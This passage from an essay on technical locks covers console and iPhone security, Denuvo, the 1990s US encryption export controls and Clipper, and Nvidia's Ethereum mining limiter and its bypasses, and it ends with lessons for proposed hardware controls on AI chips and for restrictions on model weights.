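With the keys, anyone could sign a program that existing PlayStation 3s would accept. This was a class break that required no mistake in the hardware. Sony repaired what it could in updates and later models. It also sued Hotz, who had published one of the keys. The suit was based partly on section 1201, and the two sides settled in spring 2011.

### Why the Xbox One lasted

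Microsoft designed the Xbox One assuming that the owner might tamper with anything outside the main chip. A separate security processor inside that chip holds the keys, and the main processor cannot read them, so taking over the main processor no longer reveals them. Games and system software run in separate compartments, each with its own memory encryption key. Microsoft did not try to stop people from cutting into the chip, because it judged that such an attack would cost more than several games.

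Pure Xbox's *The day has finally arrived* (2026) reports that the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented the first full break of the Xbox One at a conference in March 2026. He made the chip's voltage drop at two precise moments, disrupting the boot ROM's start-up routine. He had to build new tools to follow what the chip was doing, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* says that finding the right moments took between 100,000 and millions of restarts. *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account that calls the attack unpatchable and says it gives access to the security processor, which lets people decrypt games.

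The Xbox One attack still has to be repeated on every console. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes it as limited to the original model and impractical for widespread use. But a decrypted game can spread to anyone who has a machine to run it on.

The Xbox One's security may have held up because it was well designed, or because hardly anyone tried to break it. From 2016, owners could pay a small fee to switch an ordinary Xbox One into a developer mode, which runs home-made software but not commercial games. This gave hobbyists a legal way to do much of what they had wanted from earlier consoles. Microsoft also began to release its own new games for Windows that year, and PC copies were usually easier to pirate. fail0verflow had made a similar argument about the PlayStation 3, which they thought went unbroken for years because the people most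 able to break it could already run Linux on it.

That can't be the whole explanation. The Xbox One's security held from 2013 to 2016, before either policy began. The late Xbox 360 also suggests that design mattered, because the known hardware attacks stopped working when Microsoft fixed the faults behind them, even though people still wanted to copy the same games. Hotz attacked the PlayStation 3 while Linux was still available on it, and he used Linux to do it. Letting owners run their own software can therefore help attackers as well as satisfy them.

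But motive probably accounts for several of the twelve years. The design made an attack very laborious, and few people had enough motive to do the work. Gaasedelen, a single persistent researcher, succeeded by manipulating the chip's power supply from the circuit board, without cutting into the chip. Microsoft had set out to prevent this sort of attack. A console with many exclusive games and no developer mode would probably have attracted such a person sooner.

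### The iPhone and Android

Apple has kept a similar lock on the iPhone, a far more popular device, which uses secure boot and normally runs only apps that Apple has approved. Hackers first removed this restriction, a process they call "jailbreaking", within weeks of the phone's release in 2007. For a while in 2010 and 2011, owners could jailbreak their phones by visiting a web page. By 2025 there was no public jailbreak for a new iPhone with current software. People who want AI chips to run only with a licence often cite the iPhone as evidence that such a lock can work.

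Updates quickly make an iPhone jailbreak out of date unless it uses a flaw in the boot ROM. When an owner installs system software, the phone requests a signature from Apple's server that is valid only for that phone and that version. Apple usually stops signing an old version within weeks of releasing a new one, so an owner who has updated cannot go back. She can refuse to update, but then she misses security fixes and apps gradually stop supporting her phone. Hackers published a boot ROM flaw in 2019 that affected every iPhone from the 4S (2011) to the X (2017). Apple could not fix it in phones already sold, but later models did not have it.

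Working attacks have also become too valuable to give away. The exploit broker Zerodium offered $1 million for a remote iPhone jailbreak in 2015 and $2 million in 2019, and Apple raised its own top reward to $2 million in 2025. Anyone who publishes an attack for free gives up that money, and Apple then fixes the flaw. The prices also show that such attacks exist and that somebody is buying them. Apple's lock works very well against ordinary owners but much less well against governments, which can buy attacks. In 2016 the FBI paid about $900,000, according to Senator Dianne Feinstein, to get into one locked iPhone.

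As with the Xbox One, iPhone owners also have less reason to break the restrictions than they once did, because Apple has added many of the features that people used to jailbreak for. The restrictions affect lawful users too, because Apple decides what they may install and governments can press Apple to remove apps. In October 2025, under pressure from the US Justice Department, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents. When a phone installs apps only from Apple's store, most owners cannot get a removed app elsewhere.

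Android owners have always been able to install apps from outside Google's store. In August 2025 Google announced that certified Android phones, which include nearly all those sold outside China, would block apps from developers who had not registered their identity with Google. The rule was due to start in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on 30 September 2026, and in other countries from 2027.

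Google argues that fraudsters talk people into installing malicious apps, then return under a new name when it blocks them. It says registration would make that harder without restricting what an app may do. F-Droid, a volunteer-run catalogue of open-source apps, replied that the rule would end the project because it cannot force its contributors to register. After protests, Google promised limited accounts for students and hobbyists, and a way for experienced users to install unregistered apps. The process Google described in March 2026 includes a one-day wait, so that a fraudster on the phone can't rush the victim through it. This preserves the owner's final say better than Apple's system does, although Google still controls the process and could make it harder later.

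### What a delay is worth

PC games run on unlocked machines, where the owner controls Windows and can run any software she likes. Denuvo, an Austrian product that publishers have used since 2014, tries to protect the game instead. It gives each copy a ticket based on the buyer's hardware and builds checks for that ticket into the game's code. A cracker has to find and disable the checks in each game separately, so for years cracking one game did little to help crack the next.

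William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, used games protected by Denuvo to estimate how much delaying a crack is worth. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, he examined 86 such games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, using reviews and player counts as proxies for sales. A simple comparison would have been misleading if crackers had concentrated on the most popular games. He found that neither price nor review scores predicted how soon a crack would appear, so he treated its timing as close to random.

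Games lose more revenue the sooner their copy protection is cracked, because they earn most of their money soon after release. According to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024), a crack in the first week cost a game about 20% of its total revenue, a crack after six weeks about 5%, and a crack after twelve weeks almost nothing.

These are estimates from indirect data, and crackers may have chosen games for reasons Volckmann could not measure. They also apply mainly to single-player games. Still, the study is some of the best evidence that copy protection can be profitable. Unlike the songs that record companies were already selling on unprotected CDs, a new PC game with Denuvo often has no unprotected version anywhere, so the lock controls the supply until somebody breaks it.

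The results support using copy protection simply to delay crackers. A publisher could profit from Denuvo even if it expected crackers to defeat it on every game, provided they took about three months. heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* reports Volckmann's conclusion that publishers could remove Denuvo after that with minimal losses, and might win over some customers who dislike it.

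Those customers face limits on activations, compulsory online checks and the risk that a game will stop working if the servers disappear, according to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*. Many players also blame Denuvo for slowing games down, which the company denies. After a cracker removed Denuvo from *Resident Evil Requiem* in 2026, one YouTuber compared that version with a pirated copy that bypassed Denuvo without removing it. The version without Denuvo showed about 5% more frames per second and used up to 2 GB less graphics memory, according to Ganesan (2026), in *Resident Evil Requiem Denuvo Protection Fully Cracked Weeks After Release*. This was one test of one game, and the bypass itself may have slowed the other copy.

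At the start of December 2025, Denuvo seemed to be winning. GSMinfo's *Куди зник voices38, найвідоміший зламувач Denuvo* recounts that EMPRESS, long its best-known cracker, had just announced her retirement. But around the end of the year, other pirates found a single method that worked on many games. They installed their own hypervisor beneath Windows, which supplied the values Denuvo's checks needed to pass and left the game almost unchanged.

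The delay then shrank from months to hours. TechSpot reported that pirates had bypassed *Resident Evil Requiem* and *Crimson Desert* within hours, and that a group called DenuvOwO was releasing tens of bypasses a day. *Denuvo cracked* (Fontana, 2026) notes that a bypass for *Pragmata* appeared before the game went on sale. By late April, pirates said they had cracked or bypassed every single-player Denuvo game except some virtual-reality titles.

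Based on Volckmann's figures, a bypass on release day should cost a publisher about a fifth of its revenue. The actual loss may have been smaller, because the early bypasses required users to switch off important Windows security features and give a stranger's software control of the whole computer. Someone soon found a way to leave the security features on, which removed part of the deterrent. Irdeto, Denuvo's parent company, said it was working on a countermeasure.

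An anonymous cracker called voices38 was meanwhile removing Denuvo from games, which spared users the risky software. voices38 cracked *Resident Evil Requiem* in under 40 days, and claimed to need only about two weeks with the right tools. On 14 September 2026 Denuvo sued voices38 in California over 26 games. Denuvo could not sue for copying because it does not own the games, but the DMCA lets anyone harmed by the breaking of a lock sue, as Van der Sar explains in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*. Denuvo did not know who voices38 was. VGC's *Denuvo asks to subpoena Discord, Valve and Reddit to identify hacker* reports that Denuvo asked the court to order the three companies to hand over account details, including those of seven Steam profiles.

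The suit had some effect before any ruling. DenuvOwO disbanded in September, reportedly because of it, and voices38 published nothing for more than a month. Then voices38 cracked *Phantom Blade Zero* less than a month after its release, according to eTeknix's *Phantom Blade Zero's Denuvo Protection Has Been Cracked*. The game had already sold more than four million copies across all platforms. If Volckmann's estimates still hold, a crack at that point costs between 5% and 20% of PC revenue, so Denuvo had still protected some of the publisher's revenue.

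## Limits on encryption software in the 1990s

For most of the 1990s, American companies needed an arms export licence to sell strong encryption software abroad. Any general-purpose computer can run such software. The objection to it came from the National Security Agency (NSA) rather than from copyright owners. The NSA intercepts foreign communications for the US government and stood to lose much of what it collected if encryption spread. Unlike buyers of copy-protected films, users of encryption software also wanted the protection to work.

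### Software on the munitions list

*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) traces how the government came to rely on export law. Diffie and Landau both opposed the controls, and Whitfield Diffie had helped invent public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without agreeing on a key in advance. When academics began publishing such work in the 1970s, the NSA hoped for legal limits on research, but a committee set up to study the problem proposed only that researchers voluntarily show the agency their papers. Nobody seriously tried to get Congress to restrict the use of encryption at home, but export laws already covered "munitions", which included all encryption.

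Each export of a munition needed its own licence naming the customer, but manufacturers who sold through resellers often didn't know who the final customer would be. Approval took weeks or months. The law also didn't require officials to consider whether a ban would work, so they could refuse a licence even if the buyer could easily get something similar elsewhere.

Officials tried to separate civilian from military encryption by strength. This was hard because a system strong enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can also protect a top-secret message. In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, on quick approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month. Because each extra bit doubles the number of possible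 keys, the same machine would have needed about 5,500 years to break a 56-bit key, the length used in the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's own standard for unclassified data. The designers of the DVD's encryption later worked within the same 40-bit limit.

Forty-bit encryption was too weak to protect business plans or personnel records, but it was still a problem for the NSA. An interception system has a fraction of a second to determine whether a message is worth recording, so it can't spend a month decrypting each one. Even weak encryption would have seriously hampered the agency if a few percent of the world's traffic had used it.

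The export rules also weakened encryption inside the United States, even though people there could legally use any strength they liked. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Maintaining a second, stronger version for the home market cost extra, and foreign customers would realize that theirs was inferior. Few buyers chose a product for its security, so companies often left strong encryption out.

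Netscape made two versions of its web browser, with 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for everyone else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, took eight days to find the key to a message encrypted by the 40-bit export version, using idle time on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

### PGP and the printed book

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer with no previous experience in cryptography, released a free email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in June 1991. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. Others put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Federal authorities spent about three years investigating whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, and a grand jury in San Jose considered the case for more than a year. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without explanation.

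Diffie and Landau suspect that a book containing PGP's source code contributed to this. Source code is the text programmers write, which a computer translates into instructions it can run. MIT Press published the book in a typeface that scanners could easily read. The government did not challenge the implied claim that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the book.

Printing was a slow way to export software, but it worked. In 1997 volunteers across Europe scanned and corrected more than 6,000 printed pages to rebuild a new version of PGP outside the United States. It took them over a thousand hours. Only one group had to do this, since everyone else could download the result.

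### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the government offered to let industry export stronger encryption if the police could still read the encrypted messages. Under this scheme, known as key escrow, the authorities would hold a copy of the key. The first product was Clipper, a tamper-resistant chip that used an 80-bit cipher designed by the NSA.

The year before, AT&T had announced a telephone scrambler that used ordinary DES and cost more than $1,000. Blaze (2011) writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that officials feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. They persuaded AT&T to use Clipper instead of DES and promised to buy a large number of the new models. AT&T recalled the DES models, which quickly disappeared from the market.

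A Clipper call worked roughly like this:

1. Each chip had a serial number and its own secret unit key. Two government agencies each held one share of that key, and neither share was any use without the other.
2. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a fresh 80-bit session key to encrypt it.
3. The chip then sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The block contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, the session key encrypted with the unit key, and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting errors or changes. The chip encrypted the whole block with a key common to all Clipper chips.
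4. The receiving chip refused to decrypt the call until it had a field that passed the check.
5. Police with a wiretap could open the field, read the serial number and ask the two agencies for their shares. They could then recover the session key and listen to the call.

Matt Blaze, a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, wondered what stopped people from using the cipher without giving the police a usable field. The NSA lent him a card containing a related chip and agreed to let him publish his findings. In 1994 he discovered that the receiving chip couldn't verify the encrypted session key, because it didn't have the sending chip's unit key. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, which had 65,536 possible values. A user could therefore try random fields on her own chip until one passed, then send that one. The recipient needed no modified equipment, and a wiretapper who decrypted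 the field would find nothing useful.

The search took an average of about 40 minutes on Blaze's card, too slow for starting a telephone call but not for encrypting email. A 32-bit checksum would have raised this to about five years, but the other data left no room for one in the 128-bit block.

NIST (1994), the standards agency that had adopted the scheme, replied that the scheme had met its basic objective of giving users very secure communications while preserving lawful wiretaps, and that nobody had to use it. This reply is partly fair, because anyone prepared to forge access fields could have used PGP instead. But by stressing that use was voluntary, NIST also conceded the critics' main objection, that criminals had no reason to choose encryption the government had announced it could read.

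Few customers chose the scheme, and AT&T was the only company that produced a full product based on it. Even so, officials had kept DES out of a major American manufacturer's telephone by persuading that one company. They could not do the same with a program that thousands of people had already copied.

### Is source code speech?

Three Americans challenged the export rules in court. Philip Karn, an engineer, began by asking the State Department in 1994 whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that included the source code for several strong ciphers. The department said he could, but when he asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, it classified the disk as a munition. *The Applied Cryptography Case: Only Americans Can Type!* (Karn, 2000) describes the dispute.

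Karn lost the first round, *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, in March 1996. Judge Charles Richey assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment covered source code. He held that the government was regulating the disk because it would help foreigners encrypt their messages, not because it disliked any idea in the code. Courts apply a more lenient test to rules that don't target ideas. Karn pointed out that the same code was already available abroad, but Richey refused to second-guess the president on foreign policy. He also thought it rational to treat the disk differently from the book, since Karn admitted that using the book's code took more time and effort.

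Daniel Bernstein did much better in California. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code filled less than four pages. His aims were both political and technical. The rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which condense data into a short number that is hard to reverse. Snuffle turned any suitable hash function into an encryption system, and Bernstein thought this showed that the distinction was absurd. The State Department told him that he needed a licence for the code, for instructions in English, and for his academic paper, although it later withdrew the claim about the paper.

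In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. The rule requiring them to get a licence before publishing therefore had to meet the strict standards for advance censorship, and it did not. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or pass the case to the president, who had no deadline, and applicants could not appeal to a court. Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow. It did not treat all software as speech, and it left open the status of object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

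The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought the majority was wrong to treat encryption source code as a text rather than a tool. Most people who download an encryption program want to use it and will never read its code, and turning source code into a working program takes only a few keystrokes. He didn't deny that Bernstein himself might have a good claim, but he would not have struck down the whole scheme just because academics sometimes use code to communicate.

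Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In April 2000 another appeals court agreed with him that the First Amendment protects source code. Judge Boyce Martin (2000), in *Junger v. Daley*, compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. But he said courts should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. He sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether it did in Junger's case.

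### The rules give way

By then the government had abandoned most of the policy. At the end of 1996 it moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department, although many of the same officials moved with it. For the next two years companies could export DES if they promised to develop products with "key recovery", a new name for key escrow. In September 1998 the government dropped that condition for keys of up to 56 bits. This did little for exporters, because customers now expected 128 bits. Two months earlier the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had used a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 to break a DES message in 56 hours.

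In Congress, a bill to relax the controls had cleared five House committees by September 1999, when Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would make similar changes by regulation. Under the rules that took effect in January 2000, key length was no longer a major factor. Companies could export most mass-market products after a single review, and anyone could post open-source encryption code online after notifying the government. Sales to foreign governments and exports of products for protecting large communications networks remained more tightly controlled.

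Diffie and Landau attribute the retreat partly to the internet and open-source software. If an American operating system left the country without encryption but with its source code, foreign programmers could easily add the missing parts. The government also wanted to buy cheaper off-the-shelf software with decent security, which companies had little reason to make while they couldn't export it.

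The new rules ended the court cases before the higher courts had settled the main question. In February 1999 a new judge had granted Karn a hearing on evidence, which might have tested whether keeping the disk in the country did any good. Karn (1999) called this good news, but he dropped the case once he could export the code. The California court withdrew its Bernstein ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the panel never did. Bernstein (2003) reports in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* that a government lawyer later said officials would not enforce several parts of the new rules, and that the case ended in 2003. Junger settled rather than risk his victory, according to an account on LinuxSecurity that appears to be his own.

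The slogan "code is speech" is true, but it is a weaker legal defence than it sounds. Trial judges upheld the encryption controls against challenges from Karn and Junger. The Supreme Court never ruled on the controls, and no appeals court decided whether the security interest behind them was strong enough to justify them. In the 2001 DeCSS case, the Second Circuit accepted that code was speech but still upheld an order against posting DeCSS, because the law was aimed at what the program did.

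### Who got strong encryption, and who didn't

The controls did not keep strong encryption from people who looked for it. Anyone with a home computer could run PGP, and after the first upload nobody could withdraw it. The code on Karn's disk had been on foreign websites for years. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

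The controls had much more effect on people who used whatever encryption came with their software. Diffie and Landau, who had good reason to play down the policy's achievements, say that it succeeded for forty of its fifty years, and that in 2000 encryption still protected only a minuscule share of the world's communications. They also attribute this low use to technical difficulty and the cost of building encryption into networks before most people had it. The controls were only part of the cause, but they gave large companies a strong reason not to build encryption in.

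The export limits were still weakening web security in 2015. Web software of the 1990s included "export-grade" settings so that it could communicate with foreign versions, and many servers still accepted them. In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK, which let someone who controlled part of the network secretly change a browser's opening request so that it asked for export-grade encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit public key, the longest the old export rules allowed, and several major browsers accepted it although they had never asked for it. Public-key systems need longer keys than ordinary ciphers, and breaking a 512-bit key took several hours and about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of websites with trusted security certificates were vulnerable.

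Logjam, which researchers announced in May 2015, exploited export-grade settings in another method of agreeing on keys and affected about 8% of the million most popular sites. These settings existed only because of the export rules, but companies could have removed them at any time after 2000, so the rules were not the only cause of the vulnerability. The people at risk in 2015 included Americans, whom the rules had supposedly never covered.

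Defenders of the controls can reply that they never expected to stop everyone. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reported in 1996 that one purpose of the controls was to delay the spread of strong encryption. William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, told the court in Karn's case that more encryption products would make it easier for foreign targets to hide information. This can be true even if some targets already have PGP. An agency that scans huge amounts of traffic benefits from each year that most of it stays unencrypted, and careless targets use ordinary products.

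By that standard, the policy probably worked for a while. It is harder to judge whether the delay did more good than harm, because the intelligence it preserved is secret. The council's panel included many former officials, and thirteen of its sixteen members had security clearances, but it still concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages and recommended loosening the controls.

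### The comparison with AI

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for advanced AI, has cited Clipper to oppose proposals for built-in controls on AI chips. In an August 2025 post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that Clipper had shown how government access creates a central weakness that attackers can exploit. Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing such controls, and the history supports Reber only in part. Critics did fear that someone would steal the escrowed keys, but the flaw Blaze found let users escape government surveillance and did not let outsiders listen in. Clipper is better evidence that one small design decision can make a control fail, especially when its designers keep the details secret.

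Others have used the court cases to ask whether a government could forbid publishing model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough computing power can use to run the model. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued in *Lawfare* in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute them. The encryption rulings depended on programmers reading and writing source code to communicate ideas, whereas nobody reads billions of weights for what they express. In this respect weights are more like object code, whose First Amendment status Fletcher left undecided.

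The usual objection to the comparison is that frontier AI needs scarce hardware and encryption does not. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies make and which governments can count and withhold. The United States has tried to do this with its export controls on AI chips. PGP ran on computers people already had, so governments had no comparable hardware to withhold.

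This is a strong reply about training, but a weaker one about models that already exist. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, and many open-weight models, which anyone may download, run on a single ordinary computer. A government trying to recall one would be in much the same position as the officials who investigated Zimmermann. It could stop large companies from selling the model, as the export rules stopped them from selling strong encryption, but it could not stop people from using the copies they already had.

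## Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia built a control into its graphics cards four years before its security chief argued against built-in controls on AI chips. The GeForce RTX 3060, which went on sale on 25 February 2021, ran games at full speed but mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum at only about half speed. This is the closest precedent for an AI chip that would recognise and restrict unwanted computations. Nobody could trigger the limit remotely, so it was not the "kill switch" that Nvidia later objected to.

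Mining was legal, and Nvidia introduced the limit because of a shortage of gaming cards. A graphics processor, or GPU, performs the same calculation on many pieces of data at once, which suits games, mining and AI. In *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, Smith and Cutress (2021) reported that Nvidia's top gaming card could earn about $15 a day from mining. Professional miners were buying cards by the pallet, sometimes straight from distributors, which left gamers with empty shelves and high prices.

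Nvidia also had commercial reasons for the limit. When the previous mining boom ended in 2018, miners sold their used cards to gamers, who then bought fewer new ones. Along with the limit, Nvidia announced a separate line of mining cards with no display outputs, which gamers would not want second-hand. These cards were not very attractive to miners either, because the fastest was slower at mining than the existing RTX 3080 gaming card and used over 40% more power.

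### How the card recognised mining

Ethereum miners put numbers through a set formula together with the latest transactions, competing to find one that gave a small enough result. They could only find one by guessing, and a card's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes per second.

Ethereum's designers had made guessing depend more on memory than on arithmetic, so that specialised mining chips would have less of an advantage. Each guess required 64 reads of 128 bytes, or 8,192 bytes in all, from unpredictable places in a table of several gigabytes. An unrestricted RTX 3060 made about 42 million guesses a second, so it read about 344 gigabytes a second, close to the 360 its memory could supply. Hardly any other program reads memory at random, at nearly full speed, for hours.

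Nvidia's announcement, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), said only that the card's driver detected "specific attributes" of Ethereum mining. A driver is the software through which an operating system controls a device. Nvidia did not publish the test, but the memory traffic would have been an obvious sign to look for.

Miners also had little freedom to disguise their mining. Other computers on the Ethereum network checked every winning guess and rejected any that came from a different formula, so a miner could rewrite her program only if it still produced the same results.

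### The "secure handshake"

Smith and Cutress called the limit "driver-based DRM" and predicted that miners would need to hack only one driver to remove it from every RTX 3060. Nvidia answered that the limit did not depend on the driver alone. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, the company described a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware, the built-in software that starts the card.

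The card accepted only firmware and drivers signed by Nvidia, much as a games console accepts only software signed by its manufacturer, so miners could not simply edit the limit out of a driver. But a valid signature proves only that Nvidia approved the driver, so the card would also accept one from which Nvidia had accidentally omitted the limit.

The limit lost its effect in stages over the next fourteen months. The table shows the speed of individual cards in tests before and after each change, in millions of guesses per second.

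| Date | What changed | Card | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Nvidia's own driver removed the limit | RTX 3060 | 22 | 42 |
| August 2021 | A mining program recovered part of the speed | RTX 3060 Ti | 30 | 40.5 |
| May 2022 | A mining program bypassed the limit | RTX 3080 Ti | 77 | 108–110 |

### The driver Nvidia could not recall

In March 2021 Nvidia released a trial driver, version 470.05, to developers and members of Microsoft's Windows testing programme. Journalists soon noticed that it removed the limit. Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* describes a test in which changing the driver alone restored the card's full speed. Nvidia admitted that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and took it down, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* notes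 that other sites already had copies.

Nvidia could not stop those copies from working. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that the card accepted the driver because its signature was genuine, and that the driver had no expiry date. Unlike an iPhone, the RTX 3060 did not require its maker's approval each time old software was installed.

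Nvidia could have programmed later drivers to block the faulty one, but the block would have worked only on machines where people installed those later drivers. Gamers usually want new drivers because they make new games run better. A miner runs the same program every day and can keep an old driver for as long as the card lasts, so updates are a poor way to enforce a rule against people who don't need to update.

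The mistake did not remove the limit in every setup. The driver ran only on Windows, while large mining operations mostly used Linux. Notebookcheck reported that the driver removed the limit only if the RTX 3060 was the computer's main graphics card and had a display attached, which ruled out most of the cards in a machine built for mining.

### Revised cards and partial bypasses

Nvidia responded by changing the cards it had not yet sold, leaving those already sold at full speed. From May 2021 it shipped a revised RTX 3060 and extended the limit to new RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070*, reports that these cards' firmware required a minimum driver version, which kept owners from using older drivers that lacked the limit. The three models that had originally gone on sale without a limit now carried a "Lite Hash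 Rate" label, so buyers knew the new versions were limited.

The revised limit held for less than three months. On 15 August NebuTech released a version of its mining program, NBMiner, that recovered up to 70% of a card's full speed. The limiter stayed on, but it evidently tolerated some mining before it reacted, and NBMiner kept the card close to that point. *NBMiner v39.0*, the release notes, describes a setting for the target speed, with 68% as the default, and warns that a higher target was more likely to make the card lock itself to a low speed. Another program, T-Rex, used the remaining capacity to mine a second cryptocurrency at the same time.

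Any detector with a threshold has to balance missed detections against false alarms. If Nvidia had made the limiter more sensitive, NBMiner would have recovered less mining speed, but the card would have been more likely to slow down a game or a scientific program by mistake.

In February 2022 a group called Lapsus$ stole internal data from Nvidia and demanded that the company remove the mining limit from its cards. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that the group threatened to publish a bypass if Nvidia refused, but apparently did not do so because police arrested several suspected members. The group also stole two expired certificates that Nvidia had used to sign software. Windows still accepted drivers signed with them, and other criminals soon used them to sign malware. A company that relies on secret keys and an unpublished test has to protect both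 for as long as its customers use the product.

On 7 May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced that its QuickMiner program could restore full speed on nearly all the limited cards. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* confirmed this on an RTX 3080 Ti, but found that a 12 GB version of the RTX 3080 with a newer limiter stayed slow. Less than two weeks later, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022), NiceHash had recovered 90% of the speed on cards with the newer limiter.

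This was a class break, since anyone with one of the affected cards could download the program. NiceHash did not explain how the program worked, probably to keep rivals from copying the method and Nvidia from blocking it.

### Did more cards reach gamers?

Halving a card's mining speed more than doubles the time it takes to pay for itself, because the electricity bill doesn't halve. At the prices Legit Reviews gave for March 2021, an RTX 3060 bought for $329 would have paid for itself in about 74 days at 42 million guesses a second, and about 152 days at 22 million. Miners would have preferred an unlimited card, but they could still make money with a limited one.

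After Nvidia put the limit on most of its new gaming cards, fewer miners had that choice. In PC Gamer's *Miners say Nvidia's cryptocurrency limiter hasn't deterred them from buying GPUs*, a miner who owned nearly thirty limited RTX 3060s said he had bought them because more were available. Another had switched to mining a cryptocurrency that the limiter did not affect. NiceHash claimed that the limit "did not discourage miners at all".

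These sources are not very reliable. NiceHash made money from mining, and interviews with people who bought limited cards leave out those who decided not to. But the sources show that the limit failed to deter some of the buyers it was aimed at.

Retail prices don't settle the question either. Wccftech thought in August 2021 that prices were returning to normal, but in January 2022 PC Gamer still expected the shortage to last into 2023. Prices then fell steadily for months before the full bypass. The supply of cards and the profits from mining were both changing over this period, so a fall in price isn't enough to show that the limit worked. Isolating its effect would require comparing how many limited and unlimited cards of the same model went to miners, but PC Gamer noted that it was hard to tell where cards went after sale.

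Nvidia reported sales of about $550 million from its separate mining cards in the financial year that ended in January 2022, mostly in the first half. This was small next to its gaming sales of more than $12 billion. The shortage may have contributed more to the mining card sales than the limit did, since miners were buying almost any card they could get.

Smith and Cutress did not think at the start that Nvidia could beat supply and demand, but they would have counted the limit as a success if shops had anything better in stock than a very basic card. By that modest standard, it may well have helped a little, especially between May and August 2021, when the revised cards were fully restricted. For most of the following nine months, the cards were held to 70% of their mining speed, which still made them less attractive to miners.

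The full bypass was worth much less when NiceHash released it than it would have been a year earlier. Tom's Hardware calculated in May 2022 that an RTX 3080 Ti earned about $3.50 a day and would take nearly a year to pay for itself. In September 2022 Ethereum stopped using mining, which ended most of the demand that the limit was meant to reduce. Nvidia had only needed to hold miners back until the boom ended, and it came fairly close to doing so.

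The limit barely affected most lawful users. Smith saw it slow down only Ethereum mining on the RTX 3060. The people most affected were owners who wanted to mine, which they had a right to do, and anyone who downloaded a fake unlocking program that contained malware.

### Why AI would be harder to recognise

In a comment on Smith and Cutress's article, Billy Tallis pointed out that Intel can easily stop people from running a processor above its rated speed, because the chip can measure its own speed, but that detecting what a program is being used for is a different kind of problem. He thought Nvidia was in effect committing to build an antivirus engine into its drivers, and expected the attempt to end badly. It went better than he feared with Ethereum, because Ethereum's calculation was so unusual and miners could not alter it.

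AI has neither of these features. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites studies which found that over 90% of the arithmetic in large language models is matrix multiplication, in which the chip multiplies and adds up large grids of numbers. Engineers and scientists use the same operation in simulations, and Nvidia's gaming cards use it to sharpen the picture. An AI developer also doesn't have to prove to a network of strangers that she used a fixed formula, so she can change the size of the grids, reorder the work or split it between machines, as long as the model still works.

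Even a chip that always detected AI would not be enough to enforce most of the rules people have in mind. Training a model to design medicines and training one to design poisons can involve the same operations in the same order, with different data. Preventing a 3D printer from making guns is difficult for a similar reason, because a harmless part can have the same shape as a forbidden one.

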